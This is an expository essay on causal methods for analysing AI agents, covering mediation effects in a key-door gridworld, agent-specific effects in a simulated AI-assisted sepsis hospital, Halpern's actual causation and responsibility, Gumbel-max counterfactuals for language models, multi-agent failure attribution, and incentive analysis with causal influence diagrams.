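Déletang and colleagues studied whether the state of a door influences an agent's reward through the agent's decision to fetch a key. The agent is in a room with the key and the door, and the reward is behind the door. The door starts open or closed at random, and the agent needs the key only if it is closed. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors, and agent B trained only with closed ones. Both nearly always collect the reward.

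| Query | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets reward, seen to take the key | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| Gets reward, seen to leave the key | 0.989 | 0.445 |
| Gets reward, made to take the key | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Gets reward, made to leave the key | 0.497 | 0.334 |
| Takes the key, door set to closed | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Takes the key, door set to open | 0.513 | 0.996 |
| Gets reward, door closed | 0.960 | 0.988 |
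| Gets reward, door open | 0.995 | 0.995 |

A takes the key in about half of the rooms with an open door, perhaps when the key lies on its way, so the write-up overstates the pattern when it describes A as picking up the key only if the door is closed. B takes the key whether the door is open or closed.

Forcing A to take or leave the key shows that having it raises A's success rate by 0.48. In observational data, A succeeds slightly more often without the key because it leaves the key only when the door is open. Forcing the choice removes this confounding.

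To measure the pathway, the researchers chained the two links together:

f(d) = Σ_k P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) P(K = k | do(D = d))

D is the door, K is whether the agent takes the key, and R is the reward. For agent A, a closed door gives 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978, and an open door gives 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744. The difference is 0.234 for agent A and about 0.001 for agent B. So the door's state affects the reward through A's choice about the key but has almost no effect through B's.

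The pathway has no effect for B because its first link is missing, but the key still matters to B, and the second link is even stronger than A's. If B always fails at a closed door without a key, and half the doors are open, then 0.334 implies that B reaches the reward in only two-thirds of the open rooms when it has to leave the key. B may fail in the other open rooms, where it doesn't need the key, because it never saw an open door in training.

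### Why the reference state matters

Déletang and colleagues call f a nested potential response, but it differs from the nested counterfactual in a natural indirect effect. The term P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) averages over rooms with open and closed doors. A natural indirect effect instead holds the door in one state and changes only the agent's choice about the key, to what it would be if the door were in the other state.

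The paper does not split the forced results by door, but we can infer them from its table. Without the key, Agent A's success rate should be zero when the door is closed and about 0.995 when it is open. These average 0.4975, almost exactly the reported 0.497. With the key and a closed door, A succeeds about 0.960/0.998 = 0.962 of the time.

If the door is held closed while A's rate of taking the key rises from the open-door level to the closed-door level, success rises by 0.962 × (0.998 − 0.513), or about 0.47. If the door is held open, the same change has an effect of about zero, because an open door doesn't require a key. The published 0.234 for this pathway is the average of these two effects.

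This also means that direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Closing the door lowers A's success rate by only 0.035, from 0.995 to 0.960. Starting from an open door, the natural direct effect of closing it is 0.962 × 0.513 − 0.995 = −0.502, because A would lack the key in nearly half of the rooms. The natural indirect effect from the same starting point is zero. The remaining +0.467 comes from the interaction between the two paths, since taking the key helps only when the door is closed. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) describes a three-way split of the total effect that includes this interaction as a separate term.

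Pearl proves that the total effect of going from x* to x equals the natural direct effect of that change minus the natural indirect effect of going back from x to x*. Here the total effect is −0.502 − (−0.467) = −0.035. This correction was unnecessary for the recommender because its clicks are a simple sum, in which agitation adds 0.3 regardless of the post.

A statement such as "30% of the effect runs through the key" is therefore incomplete without a reference state. The closed door is the useful reference for someone worried about agent A failing, because it shows what would go wrong if A stopped adapting to the door.

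### When experiments can separate the pathways

A randomised trial can measure a total effect without knowledge of the mediators. Natural effects are harder to measure because they involve one person or system in two incompatible situations. For example, a researcher cannot show a user only the calm post and also observe how agitated the inflammatory post would have made them at that moment.

The usual way around this is to assume that Y(x*, m) and M(x) are independent. In the recommender, this says that the users whom the inflammatory post would agitate do not differ from the others in how many clicks they would make on the calm post at a given level of agitation. The analyst can then combine results from different users:

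E[Y(x*, M(x))] = Σ_m E[Y | x*, m] P(m | x)

Steen and Vansteelandt stress that no experiment can verify this "cross-world" assumption, because no experiment observes both quantities in the same user. A structural causal model with independent background factors implies the assumption, so researchers can easily adopt it without noticing.

The assumption fails when a hidden cause affects both the mediator and the outcome. For example, boredom might make users easier to agitate and quicker to click. Randomising the post does not help, because the trial did not randomise agitation. Measuring boredom and adjusting for it helps, provided that the post does not affect boredom.

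Steen and Vansteelandt illustrate the harder case with a trial in which 1,249 unemployed people received invitations to job-search workshops and 552 others received a booklet. The question is how much of the workshops' effect on depression comes from finding work. The workshops may also raise confidence, which can help people find work and can relieve depression by itself. An analysis that leaves out confidence is therefore confounded, but adjusting for confidence removes part of the effect under study, since some people find work because the workshop made them more confident.

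In this case, the nested counterfactual requires confidence to have its workshop value on the way to employment and its booklet value on the way to depression. Such a variable is called a recanting witness, after a witness who gives a statement and then retracts it. Pearl's 2001 paper left open which path-specific effects can be estimated from data. In 2005, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showed that in graphs without hidden variables, a path-specific effect can be estimated if and only if there is no recanting witness.

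The recommender example shows the problem if we change it so that agitated users stay on the site longer, and a long stay brings 0.5 extra clicks, but only from agitated users. To isolate the effect through length of stay, we would show the calm post, keep agitation at the level that post produces, and give each user the length of stay that the inflammatory post would have produced.

In the original table, both posts agitate types 1 and 2. These users stay long after either post and still bring in 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 clicks, so the effect through length of stay is zero. With the same swap as before, the calm post agitates types 9 and 10 instead. Types 9 and 10 would not stay long after the inflammatory post, so the 0.10 clicks are lost, and the users who gain a long stay are calm and add no clicks. The effect is now −0.10, but an experimenter who cannot see user types still cannot tell the two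 versions apart.

Some path-specific effects can be estimated even when there is a recanting witness. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a cause that affects an outcome along four paths, through a first mediator only, a second only, both or neither. Data cannot separate the effects of the two paths through the first mediator, but they do determine their sum. The effect through the second mediator alone is easier to estimate, because the first mediator keeps its reference value throughout. According to *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026), estimating this effect when the first mediator is observed requires that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each treatment, that there is no unmeasured confounding, and that a cross-world independence holds.

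*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) replaces nested counterfactuals with ordinary interventions on an expanded graph, in which the cause is split into components that act along different arrows. This suits software agents well. For example, an experimenter could show agent A an image of a closed door when the door is open, which separates what A sees from what A can walk through. Splitting the cause does not remove a recanting witness, because the conflict there is between the values a later variable would have to pass on along different paths.

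**What a simulator adds.** With a rewindable simulator, an analyst can put the same agent through both situations:

1. Fix the random seed, run the episode with the door closed, and record whether the agent takes the key.
2. Run it again with the same seed and the door open, and record the reward.
3. Run it a third time with the door open, but force the choice about the key from the first run.
4. Subtract the second run's reward from the third's, and average over many seeds.

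The result is the natural indirect effect with an open door as the reference. The analyst doesn't need a cross-world assumption, having observed both worlds. A recanting witness doesn't prevent the calculation either, because the simulator can record both of its values and supply each where the definition requires it. In principle, the same procedure works when the mediator is a language model's written reasoning.

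Even with the random seed fixed, what an agent would have done in a single episode depends partly on how its program uses random numbers, which may have nothing to do with the agent's reasons. Suppose an agent goes left half the time in each of two situations. If its program goes left whenever a random number falls below 0.5, the agent makes the same choice in both situations when the seed is the same. Another program could go left below 0.5 in one situation and above 0.5 in the other. It would have the same policy, but with the same seed it would always make opposite choices in the two situations.

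### Many steps and several agents

An action early in a long task can affect the outcome through an enormous number of paths, most of which mean little to a human reader. A more useful question is how much of the effect went through other agents' reactions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a simulated hospital. An AI recommends one of eight treatments for a patient with sepsis, a clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation, and the cycle repeats. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier.

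Suppose the patient died but would have lived if the AI had recommended a different treatment. That treatment may have been better, or the clinician may have reacted to it differently. When there is only one round, we can distinguish these explanations by calculating an ordinary path-specific effect, in which the AI's treatment stays as it was but the clinician reacts as if the AI had recommended the alternative.

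The obvious extension to several rounds fails. For example, a clinician might ignore the recommendation itself and override the AI whenever the patient is in critical condition. If the alternative treatment cannot change the patient's condition in the model, it cannot change this clinician's later choices either, so the measured effect through the clinician is always zero. If it can change the condition, the measure may attribute an effect to a clinician who never overrides the AI.

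Triantafyllou and colleagues instead use three versions of events. The first is what happened. The second contains the alternative recommendation and the clinician's response to it. In the third, the AI takes all its original actions, while the clinician takes the actions from the second version. The agent-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third version and the first.

They tested it on alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Their simulated clinician had an adjustable level of trust in the AI. Even with trust fairly high (0.6), close to 40% of these changes to the AI's actions also had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. In these cases, a better result after a different recommendation would be weak evidence of the recommendation's quality.

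*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides up the total effect of an action. In its main example, a clinician accepted an AI's advice to use mechanical ventilation in round 10, and treatment failed. Giving drugs that raise blood pressure instead would have led to success with probability 0.82.

To split the 0.82, they let both agents act as they would have after the drugs, but let the patient's body respond as if it had received ventilation in round 10. The chance of success is then 0.374, which is the part of the effect that goes through the agents' later actions (45.6%). The remaining 0.446 (54.4%) is lost when the drugs do not act on the patient.

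This is Pearl's identity with the agents' actions as the mediator, and it depends on a reference in the same way. One could equally well start by letting the drugs act on the patient while both agents keep to their original actions, and the shares might then be different.

**Dividing the effect between agents.** The agents' share also includes an interaction between the two agents. Across 8,728 alternative actions, the sum of the separate effects through the clinician and the AI differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. The researchers therefore use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It adds the agents in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes, so the shares always sum to the joint effect. As a sensible measure should, it gives the simulated clinician a smaller share as the clinician's trust in the AI rises, and a share of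 zero when the clinician never overrides the AI.

A weakness appears in a second environment, where a language model plans a delivery task and instructs two actors that move around a grid. The experimenters forced one actor to pick up a green object instead of the pink one it had been told to fetch. The planner responded by sending that actor to the green delivery point, and the sampled total reward rose from 183.2 to 199.0. Yet the planner's share of the effect was zero, and the actor accounted for all of the agents' part.

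The planner scores zero because it cannot change the grid itself, and the method credits only agents whose actions change it. This score follows from the definition, but it would be a poor guide to responsibility in a system where one model gives all the orders and others carry them out.

For the part of the effect that goes through the patient's condition, the method scores each round by how much knowing that round's random events would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the ventilation example, round 13 accounts for almost all of the reduction, and in most other cases a few rounds dominate. The scores help decide which moment to examine, but they measure uncertainty rather than influence, so in an environment with no randomness every round scores zero, however much the patient's condition matters.

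As with the two programs above, all the hospital figures depend on how random events in one version of the story carry over to another. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume "noise monotonicity", meaning that each variable's values can be ordered so that a higher random draw never produces a lower value, whatever values the variable's causes are fixed at. Any pattern of observed behaviour is compatible with this assumption, so data cannot refute it.

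In a test with known answers, in which six agents moved through a network, assuming the wrong ordering could cause large errors. Nobody knows the right ordering in the hospital, but repeating the analysis there with five other orderings chosen at random led to similar conclusions. That comparison covers the general pattern and averages over many cases, so it is weaker evidence for the exact split for a single patient.

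## What caused a single decision

The maze experiments measured what influences an agent's actions on average over many runs. After an accident, people want to know what caused one particular act, and they may not be able to learn that from an average. An agent that follows its user's instructions in 99 runs out of 100 may have deleted a file in the remaining one because of a line on a web page. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes type causality, as in the general claim that "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causality, as in the claim that David got cancer last year because he had smoked for 30 years.

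### One choice at a gate

Déletang and colleagues built a grid world with two identical rooms, each containing a red and a green reward. Each room has a gate, and a randomly chosen one opens at the start. An unknown agent enters the open room and takes the red reward. The researchers asked whether it would also have taken red if the other gate had opened.

With a simulator, the analyst could rewind the episode, open the other gate and watch what the agent does. The researchers assume the analyst can't do this, as would be the case with an agent acting in the real world or a company's proprietary system. They therefore trained two agents of their own, one rewarded for collecting red and one for collecting green, and recorded what each did. They assumed the unknown agent was equally likely to be either type.

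Their results imply that a red-lover takes red with probability 0.996 and a green-lover does so with probability 0.004. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the unknown agent is a red-lover:

(0.5 × 0.996) / (0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.004) = 0.996

Now open the other gate. The agent's type stays the same, because the gate has no influence on it. A red-lover takes red with probability 0.996, and a green-lover that took red by mistake makes the same mistake again with probability 0.004:

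0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992

The answer is slightly lower than 0.996 because the agent could also make a mistake in the imagined choice. (As in the mazes, 0.996 may mean "every time".) The calculation treats mistakes at the two gates as independent. If an agent that made a mistake at one gate would always make one at the other, the answer would be exactly 1. The difference is tiny here, but this kind of assumption matters much more for language models.

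The assumed population matters even more. If 99 agents in 100 were green-lovers, the same observation would make the unknown agent a red-lover with probability 0.72, and the counterfactual answer would fall to 0.71. If there were instead a third type, as common as each of the other two, that takes red behind the gate that opened and green behind the other, the answer would be about 0.5. One observed choice cannot reveal whether such agents exist, and Déletang and colleagues accept that counterfactual claims about an agent are meaningful only given a known population of similar agents.

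Dawid objects that counterfactuals of this sort cannot be checked. An analyst could open the other gate for the same agent tomorrow, but that would test what the agent does tomorrow, not what it would have done the first time. If a stable preference drives the choice, the two will nearly always match, and the objection hardly matters in practice. It matters more when chance or some passing detail decided the act, and those are often the acts that people want explained.

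### A definition of actual cause

Lawyers commonly use the "but-for" test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. The test fails when, for example, an agent deletes a file after the user's message and a tool's output both ask for the deletion, and either request alone would have been enough. Removing just one request would not have prevented the deletion, so according to the test, neither request caused it.

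This is overdetermination, and Halpern's definition is meant to handle it. Halpern and Pearl published a first version in 2001 and an updated one in 2005, and the 2015 paper modifies it again. The definition applies to a given structural causal model with its background factors fixed. A set of events X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** X = x and the outcome both happened.
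- **AC2:** There are alternative values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set of other variables W, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values prevents the outcome.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that other variables may be held fixed at their actual values. AC3 removes irrelevant parts from a cause. Halpern notes that without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

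In the file case, changing only the user's message leaves the file deleted, whether or not we freeze the tool's output. Changing only the tool's output also leaves it deleted, whether or not we freeze the user's message. Changing both saves the file, so the two requests together are the actual cause, and each alone is only part of it. If the agent had needed both requests before acting, each would have passed the but-for test and been a cause by itself. Halpern considers it an advantage that his definition distinguishes these two situations. The earlier versions call each request a cause in both, because they let the analyst set the other request to a value it did not have.

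If either of two requests alone would have led an agent to the same decision, an investigator who removes inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause. Testing combinations of inputs avoids this error, but twenty items in an agent's context have over a million subsets. Halpern proves that even deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every causal model.

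The permission to freeze variables matters when one of two requests takes effect first. Suppose the agent reads the user's message and deletes the file before the tool's output arrives. The but-for test fails again, because without the message the agent would have acted on the tool's output. Yet the message seems to be the cause. The model needs two more variables to show this: whether the agent deleted the file in response to the message (it did) and whether it deleted the file in response to the tool (it did not). If we freeze the second at "no" and remove the message, the file is not deleted, so the message is an actual cause. No such freezing makes the deletion depend on the tool's output, so the output is not an actual cause. In Halpern's version, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first.

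The choice of variables can change what counts as a cause, even when nothing else changes. In the case where both requests were present from the start, suppose we add a variable for "the agent deleted the file because of the tool's output alone". Its actual value is "no", since the user had asked too. If we hold it at "no" and remove the user's message, the file isn't deleted, so the user's message becomes a cause by itself and the tool's output is no longer part of any cause. Adding a variable for "the agent deleted the file because of the user's message alone" would instead make the tool's output the cause.

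Halpern defends this, arguing that someone who adds a variable is expressing an interest in how the outcome came about. But in a dispute over who is at fault, each side could pick the variable that suits it. All these models predict the same deletions, so experiments on whether the agent deletes the file cannot distinguish them. That would require evidence about the steps in between.

Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and he includes a case that his own handles badly. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin, who would otherwise have done nothing, then adds poison to make the bodyguard look good, and the victim survives. If we keep the poison and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so under his definition the antidote is a cause of survival even though it prompted the poisoning. Halpern's remedy is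 to ignore imagined situations much less normal than the real one, such as the assassin adding poison when there is no antidote, but this requires the analyst to decide what is normal.

### Degrees of responsibility

Actual causation is all-or-nothing, which seems too crude for an act with several sufficient causes. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) assigns each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six voters for the winner has responsibility 1.

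For the deleted file, k is 1 because either request becomes decisive only once the other is removed. Each request therefore has responsibility 1/2. With three sufficient requests, each would have responsibility 1/3. The measure uses the 2001 definition of cause, under which each request counts as a cause on its own.

Unlike the Shapley values used for the simulated hospital, these responsibility values do not always add up to the whole effect. They total 6 for the six winning voters and 11/6 for the eleven. Responsibility also depends on which alternatives the model allows. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes two voters who control blocks of eight and three votes. The larger block has responsibility 1. The smaller has responsibility 1/2 only if the model includes the possibility of splitting the eight votes, because an even split would make the three votes decisive.

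Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew. In a firing squad of ten, only one marksman has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intention out of their definitions. Judging intention also requires comparing the outcomes an agent was pursuing with those it merely caused.

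### Replaying a random text generator

Halpern's definition assumes that the background factors are fixed, but a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. To work out what a particular reply would have been under a different prompt, the analyst has to separate that randomness from the rest of the computation and hold it fixed.

The Gumbel-max construction does this. For each possible next token i, draw a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and convert it into noise g_i = −log(−log u_i), which follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. Then choose the token with the largest value of

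log p_i + g_i

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to token i. Each token comes out with exactly its intended probability, and once the noise is fixed, chance plays no further part. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, turned this known sampling trick into a causal model, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, applied it to text.

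The procedure follows Pearl's three steps. Given a piece of text, the analyst first draws noise values that would have made the model produce exactly that text. Many sets of values would do this, so the draw is random. The analyst then changes the prompt or the model, and finally generates text again with the same noise.

However, other constructions produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, like the two programs that each went left half the time. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, which we can treat as an agent's choice between four tools. Under the original prompt, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and the agent picks tool 2. Under another prompt, they would be 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. A common way to sample is to lay the probabilities end to end as intervals between 0 and 1, draw a single random number, and pick the tool whose interval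 contains it.

| How the program samples | Tool it would have picked under the other prompt |
|---|---|
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | tool 3 |
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | tool 4 |
| Gumbel-max | tool 2 (77%) or tool 4 (23%) |

In both interval versions, the random number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the new prompt, that range corresponds to tool 3 in one ordering and tool 4 in the other. For Gumbel-max, the probability of picking tool 2 under both prompts is one divided by the sum, over the four tools, of the larger of p_j/p_2 and p′_j/p′_2. That is 1/(1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2) = 0.192. Dividing by 0.25, the probability of picking tool 2 under the original prompt, gives a 0.77 probability that the agent would still have picked tool 2 under the new one.

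The answer "tool 3" is strange because the new prompt makes tool 3 less likely and leaves tool 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such results by requiring "counterfactual stability", which allows the outcome to switch to an alternative only if that alternative has become more likely relative to the observed one. Gumbel-max meets this requirement, but Ravfogel and colleagues point out that other constructions do too. Gumbel noise is the only option if one also assumes that the sampler adds independent noise from one common distribution to each token's score and takes the highest. Psychologists have modelled human choice this way since the 1920s, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe their choice of Gumbel-max as an appeal to precedent.

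Reading the sampling code would be enough to determine what the program would have printed with the same seed. But if the program uses intervals to pick tokens, that output depends on the order in which someone numbered the vocabulary.

The construction is more reliable as a way to measure the side effects of changing a model. Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT2-XL, an older model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 75 sentences about the museum with their original noise. Only 54.6% of the new versions put the Louvre in Rome, and other details changed as well. In one sentence, the museum's founding by Bernard le Gendre in Paris in 1308 became its founding by Pope Hadrian in Rome in 1108. Continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences also changed, by a typical edit distance of 10–15%. With the noise held fixed, an unedited model would have reproduced every sentence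 exactly, so the changes must come from the edit, although their size may depend on the construction. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise for a more practical purpose, to control how closely generated student writing resembles a reference text.

Even a false counterfactual can help an analyst find a fault. Oberst and Sontag trained a treatment policy on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, and standard methods rated it better than the simulated physicians when it was worse. Their counterfactual model overrated the policy just as much, but it identified the roughly 10% of patients who had died and who, according to the model, would have lived under the new policy. One such patient's record showed the policy stopping treatment while blood glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because the researchers had deliberately hidden glucose from it.

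### Comparing meanings instead of tokens

Fixing the noise token by token creates another problem when a token's meaning depends on the situation. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and can face it (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3). The agent picks option 2. What would it have done on meeting a lion in the jungle, where option 2 means facing the lion and the other two are cautious?

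The recovered noise favours the token "2" because the agent chose that token the first time. A token-level counterfactual therefore makes it more likely that the agent faces the lion, even though we have only seen it hide from a bear.

Pona and colleagues add a variable Y for the meaning of an action in its context, such as cautious or courageous, and reason about that instead:

1. From the observed meaning (cautious), infer the background noise that affects Y.
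2. Use this noise to work out the probabilities of each meaning in the new situation.
3. Turn meanings back into actions, dividing each meaning's probability among the actions that fit it in proportion to how likely the model is to choose them anyway.

Suppose the model would normally choose the three options in the lion scene with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and step 2 gives caution a probability of 0.9. The two cautious options, 1 and 3, then get 0.45 each, and option 2, facing the lion, gets 0.1. The method needs only samples from the model, so it works even when the analyst cannot see the model's internal scores. Pona and colleagues prove that averaging the method's answers over the prior noise recovers the model's ordinary probabilities in the new situation, as any consistent counterfactual method should.

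They compared it with Ravfogel and colleagues' method on two text-generation tasks. In the first, they altered GPT2-XL's internal activations to steer 250 short biographies from male to female subjects, and used the person's profession as the meaning. In the second, they replaced the last token of a Reddit comment and used the emotion of the continuation as the meaning. The table shows how often the most likely meaning differed from the observed one.

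| Task and model | Source of the categories | Meaning-level method | Token-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | labelled professions | 4% | 40% |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | found by a language model | 12% | 38% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | labelled emotions | 2% | 32% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | found by a language model | 27% | 54% |
| Comments, Llama-3.2-1B | labelled emotions | 5% | 37% |
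| Comments, Llama-3.2-1B | found by a language model | 41% | 67% |

The meaning stays the same more often, as expected, because the method conditions on it. A somewhat more independent measure compared several counterfactual texts generated from the same original, and the meaning-level texts were more similar to one another in 72% to 82% of comparisons. The steering still worked, since the mix of male and female pronouns was about the same under both methods.

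None of this shows that the meaning-level answers are closer to the truth. If changing a biography's gender really does lead the model to change the profession, a method that favours the original profession will tend to hide that change from an analyst looking for bias. The method depends on choosing a meaning that ought to carry over. Caution is a reasonable choice for the bear and the lion, but an analyst who sorted actions by whether they involve running would get a different answer. The variable Y also needs its own noise model, so the problem of rival constructions arises for meanings too.

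The tests used small, old models. For agents choosing actions, Pona and colleagues offer only illustrative scenes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures labeled for harmful and dishonest conduct. In one, the agent had chosen a physically harmful action. Their method then raised the probability of the harmful options in a new scene, while the token-level method raised the probability of the option with the same number as the original choice. The new scene had an extra option, for which the original choice provided no noise, so the researchers had to set that noise to zero.

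### Finding the step that sank a run

When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, its developers want to know which agent went wrong and at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an agent's mistake at a given step a "decisive error" if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive error.

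The Who&When dataset contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own initial answers. The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the mistake in each log in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake.

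The models were best at naming the agent when they read the whole log at once, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Reading step by step worked best for naming the exact step, but accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for guessing. Accuracy on the step fell towards zero for the longest logs, which ran to 130 steps. Two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not do consistently better. All of these models are far behind current ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what an automated investigator could do now.

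The problems with the definition remain. When Zhang and colleagues imagine correcting a step, they also adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any salvageable run decisive, however trivial, because the imagined correction also repairs every later mistake. The experts were instead asked to pick the most serious mistake, which they acknowledge can be subjective. They also worked from the logs without rerunning anything, so their labels are informed opinions about what would have happened if a step had been corrected. Ma and colleagues come closer to testing this by restoring the run and editing the suspect step.

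*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a newer benchmark, instead defines the failure step as the earliest point after which every feasible continuation fails. The two definitions can attribute a failure to different agents. Suppose a search agent reports a wrong date at step 3, a checking agent that could have caught the error approves it at step 7, and the team then submits its answer. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the failure step is the search agent's step 3, because correcting it would have saved the task. Under the newer rule, it is the checking agent's step 7, because the task could still have succeeded until then, though a developer might reasonably want to fix both agents.

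Overdetermination is also a problem here. Suppose two agents make unrelated errors, either of which alone would make the answer wrong. Correcting only one error leaves the answer wrong, so neither agent is to blame under a strict but-for test. Zhang and colleagues' rule assigns all the blame to whichever agent erred first, while Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each error a responsibility of 1/2.

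Attribution was more reliable across a set of failures than for any single failure. For the one hand-built system in the dataset, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors, but they got the exact step wrong in more than 90% of logs.

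## Incentives: what the diagram predicts of an optimal agent

The experiments described so far need an agent that has already acted. With a causal influence diagram, a designer can work out beforehand what an optimal agent would do. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, defines four properties that a variable in the diagram can have. A variable has value of information if the agent would gain from knowing it, and a response incentive if the agent's optimal decision depends on it. It has value of control if the agent would gain from changing it, and an instrumental control incentive if the agent would gain from changing it through its decision.

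Each property has a formal definition, which requires the complete model with its functions and probabilities, and a graphical test, which requires only the arrows.

### Value of information

A variable has value of information if the agent could achieve more by observing it before deciding. Let V* be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. To check a variable X, take the model with an information link from X to the decision and the same model without it. X has value of information if

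V*(without the link) < V*(with the link)

The basic recommender gets at most 0.54 clicks per user. Adding a link from User type raises the maximum to 0.58, so knowing the type adds 0.04 clicks. The definition excludes everything downstream of the decision, such as Agitation, because an agent cannot observe the results of a choice before making it.

The graphical test relies on d-separation, a rule for reading from a graph whether one variable can carry information about another when certain other variables are known. Take any route between X and Y, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and look at each variable W along it:

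- In a chain (X → W → Y) or a fork (X ← W → Y), information passes unless W is known.
- In a collider (X → W ← Y), information passes only if W, or something downstream of W, is known.

The known variables d-separate X from Y if they block every route between them. Less obviously, knowing a collider, a variable directly affected by both of its neighbors on a route, can open that route. For example, when a coin chooses the post, the post and the user's type carry no information about each other. But both affect agitation, so among agitated users, the post does carry information about the user's type. An agitated user who saw the calm post must be of type 1 or 2.

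An observation is "nonrequisite" if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from the utilities that the decision can affect. Such an observation has no value to the agent because, given the decision and the other observations, it carries no further information about those utilities, so the best action does not depend on it. The same test applies to a variable that the agent does not yet observe, once a link from that variable to the decision is added to the diagram.

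Everitt and colleagues apply this to the university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, arrows run Race → High school → Education → Grade. Gender affects none of these. The predictor observes high school and gender, its decision is the predicted grade, and its utility is accuracy.

High school passes the test because nothing the predictor observes blocks the chain High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy. Gender has two routes to Accuracy. The first goes through the predicted grade, which is known, so the route is closed. The second is Gender → Predicted grade ← High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this route, so knowing it opens the route, but knowing High school closes it again. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. Race also has no value of information, since it adds nothing to what the predictor can infer about the grade from the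 high school.

### Response incentives and fairness

A policy responds to X if there is some intervention do(X = x) and some setting ε of the background factors for which the decision changes:

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A response that only some optimal policies make doesn't count. For example, if two predictions are equally accurate, one optimal predictor could use gender to choose between them, but another would ignore gender, so gender has no response incentive.

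The test starts by deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations, which leaves a graph called the minimal reduction. X can have a response incentive only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. This is because some optimal policy ignores all nonrequisite observations. Any optimal policy can be converted into such a policy by making it act as if those observations had fixed values. It remains optimal because the observations carried no further information about utility. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision, this policy cannot respond to X.

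For the grade predictor, the deletion removes the link from gender but keeps the link from high school. The path Race → High school → Predicted grade remains, so race can have a response incentive but gender cannot. This is possible even though race has no value of information. Adding an applicant's race as an input would not improve the predictions, but a different race could have led to a different school and so to a different prediction.

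This connects the test to counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy meets it if changing a sensitive attribute from a to a′ would leave the probability of each decision d unchanged, for applicants with any given observations pa:

P(D_a′ = d | pa, a) = P(D = d | pa, a)

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this standard if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. Kusner's graphical test checks only whether the attribute is upstream of the decision. Race and gender are both upstream, so a predictor could be unfair by either, but training for accuracy encourages only unfairness by race.

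The university could hide the high school from the predictor, which removes the response incentive on race. In a diagram this small, it also removes all the useful information, because the only remaining input is gender and the predictor can do no better than predict the same grade for every applicant. Race now has value of information, because high school no longer blocks the path from race to the grade. If a new input correlated with race, the predictor would use it.

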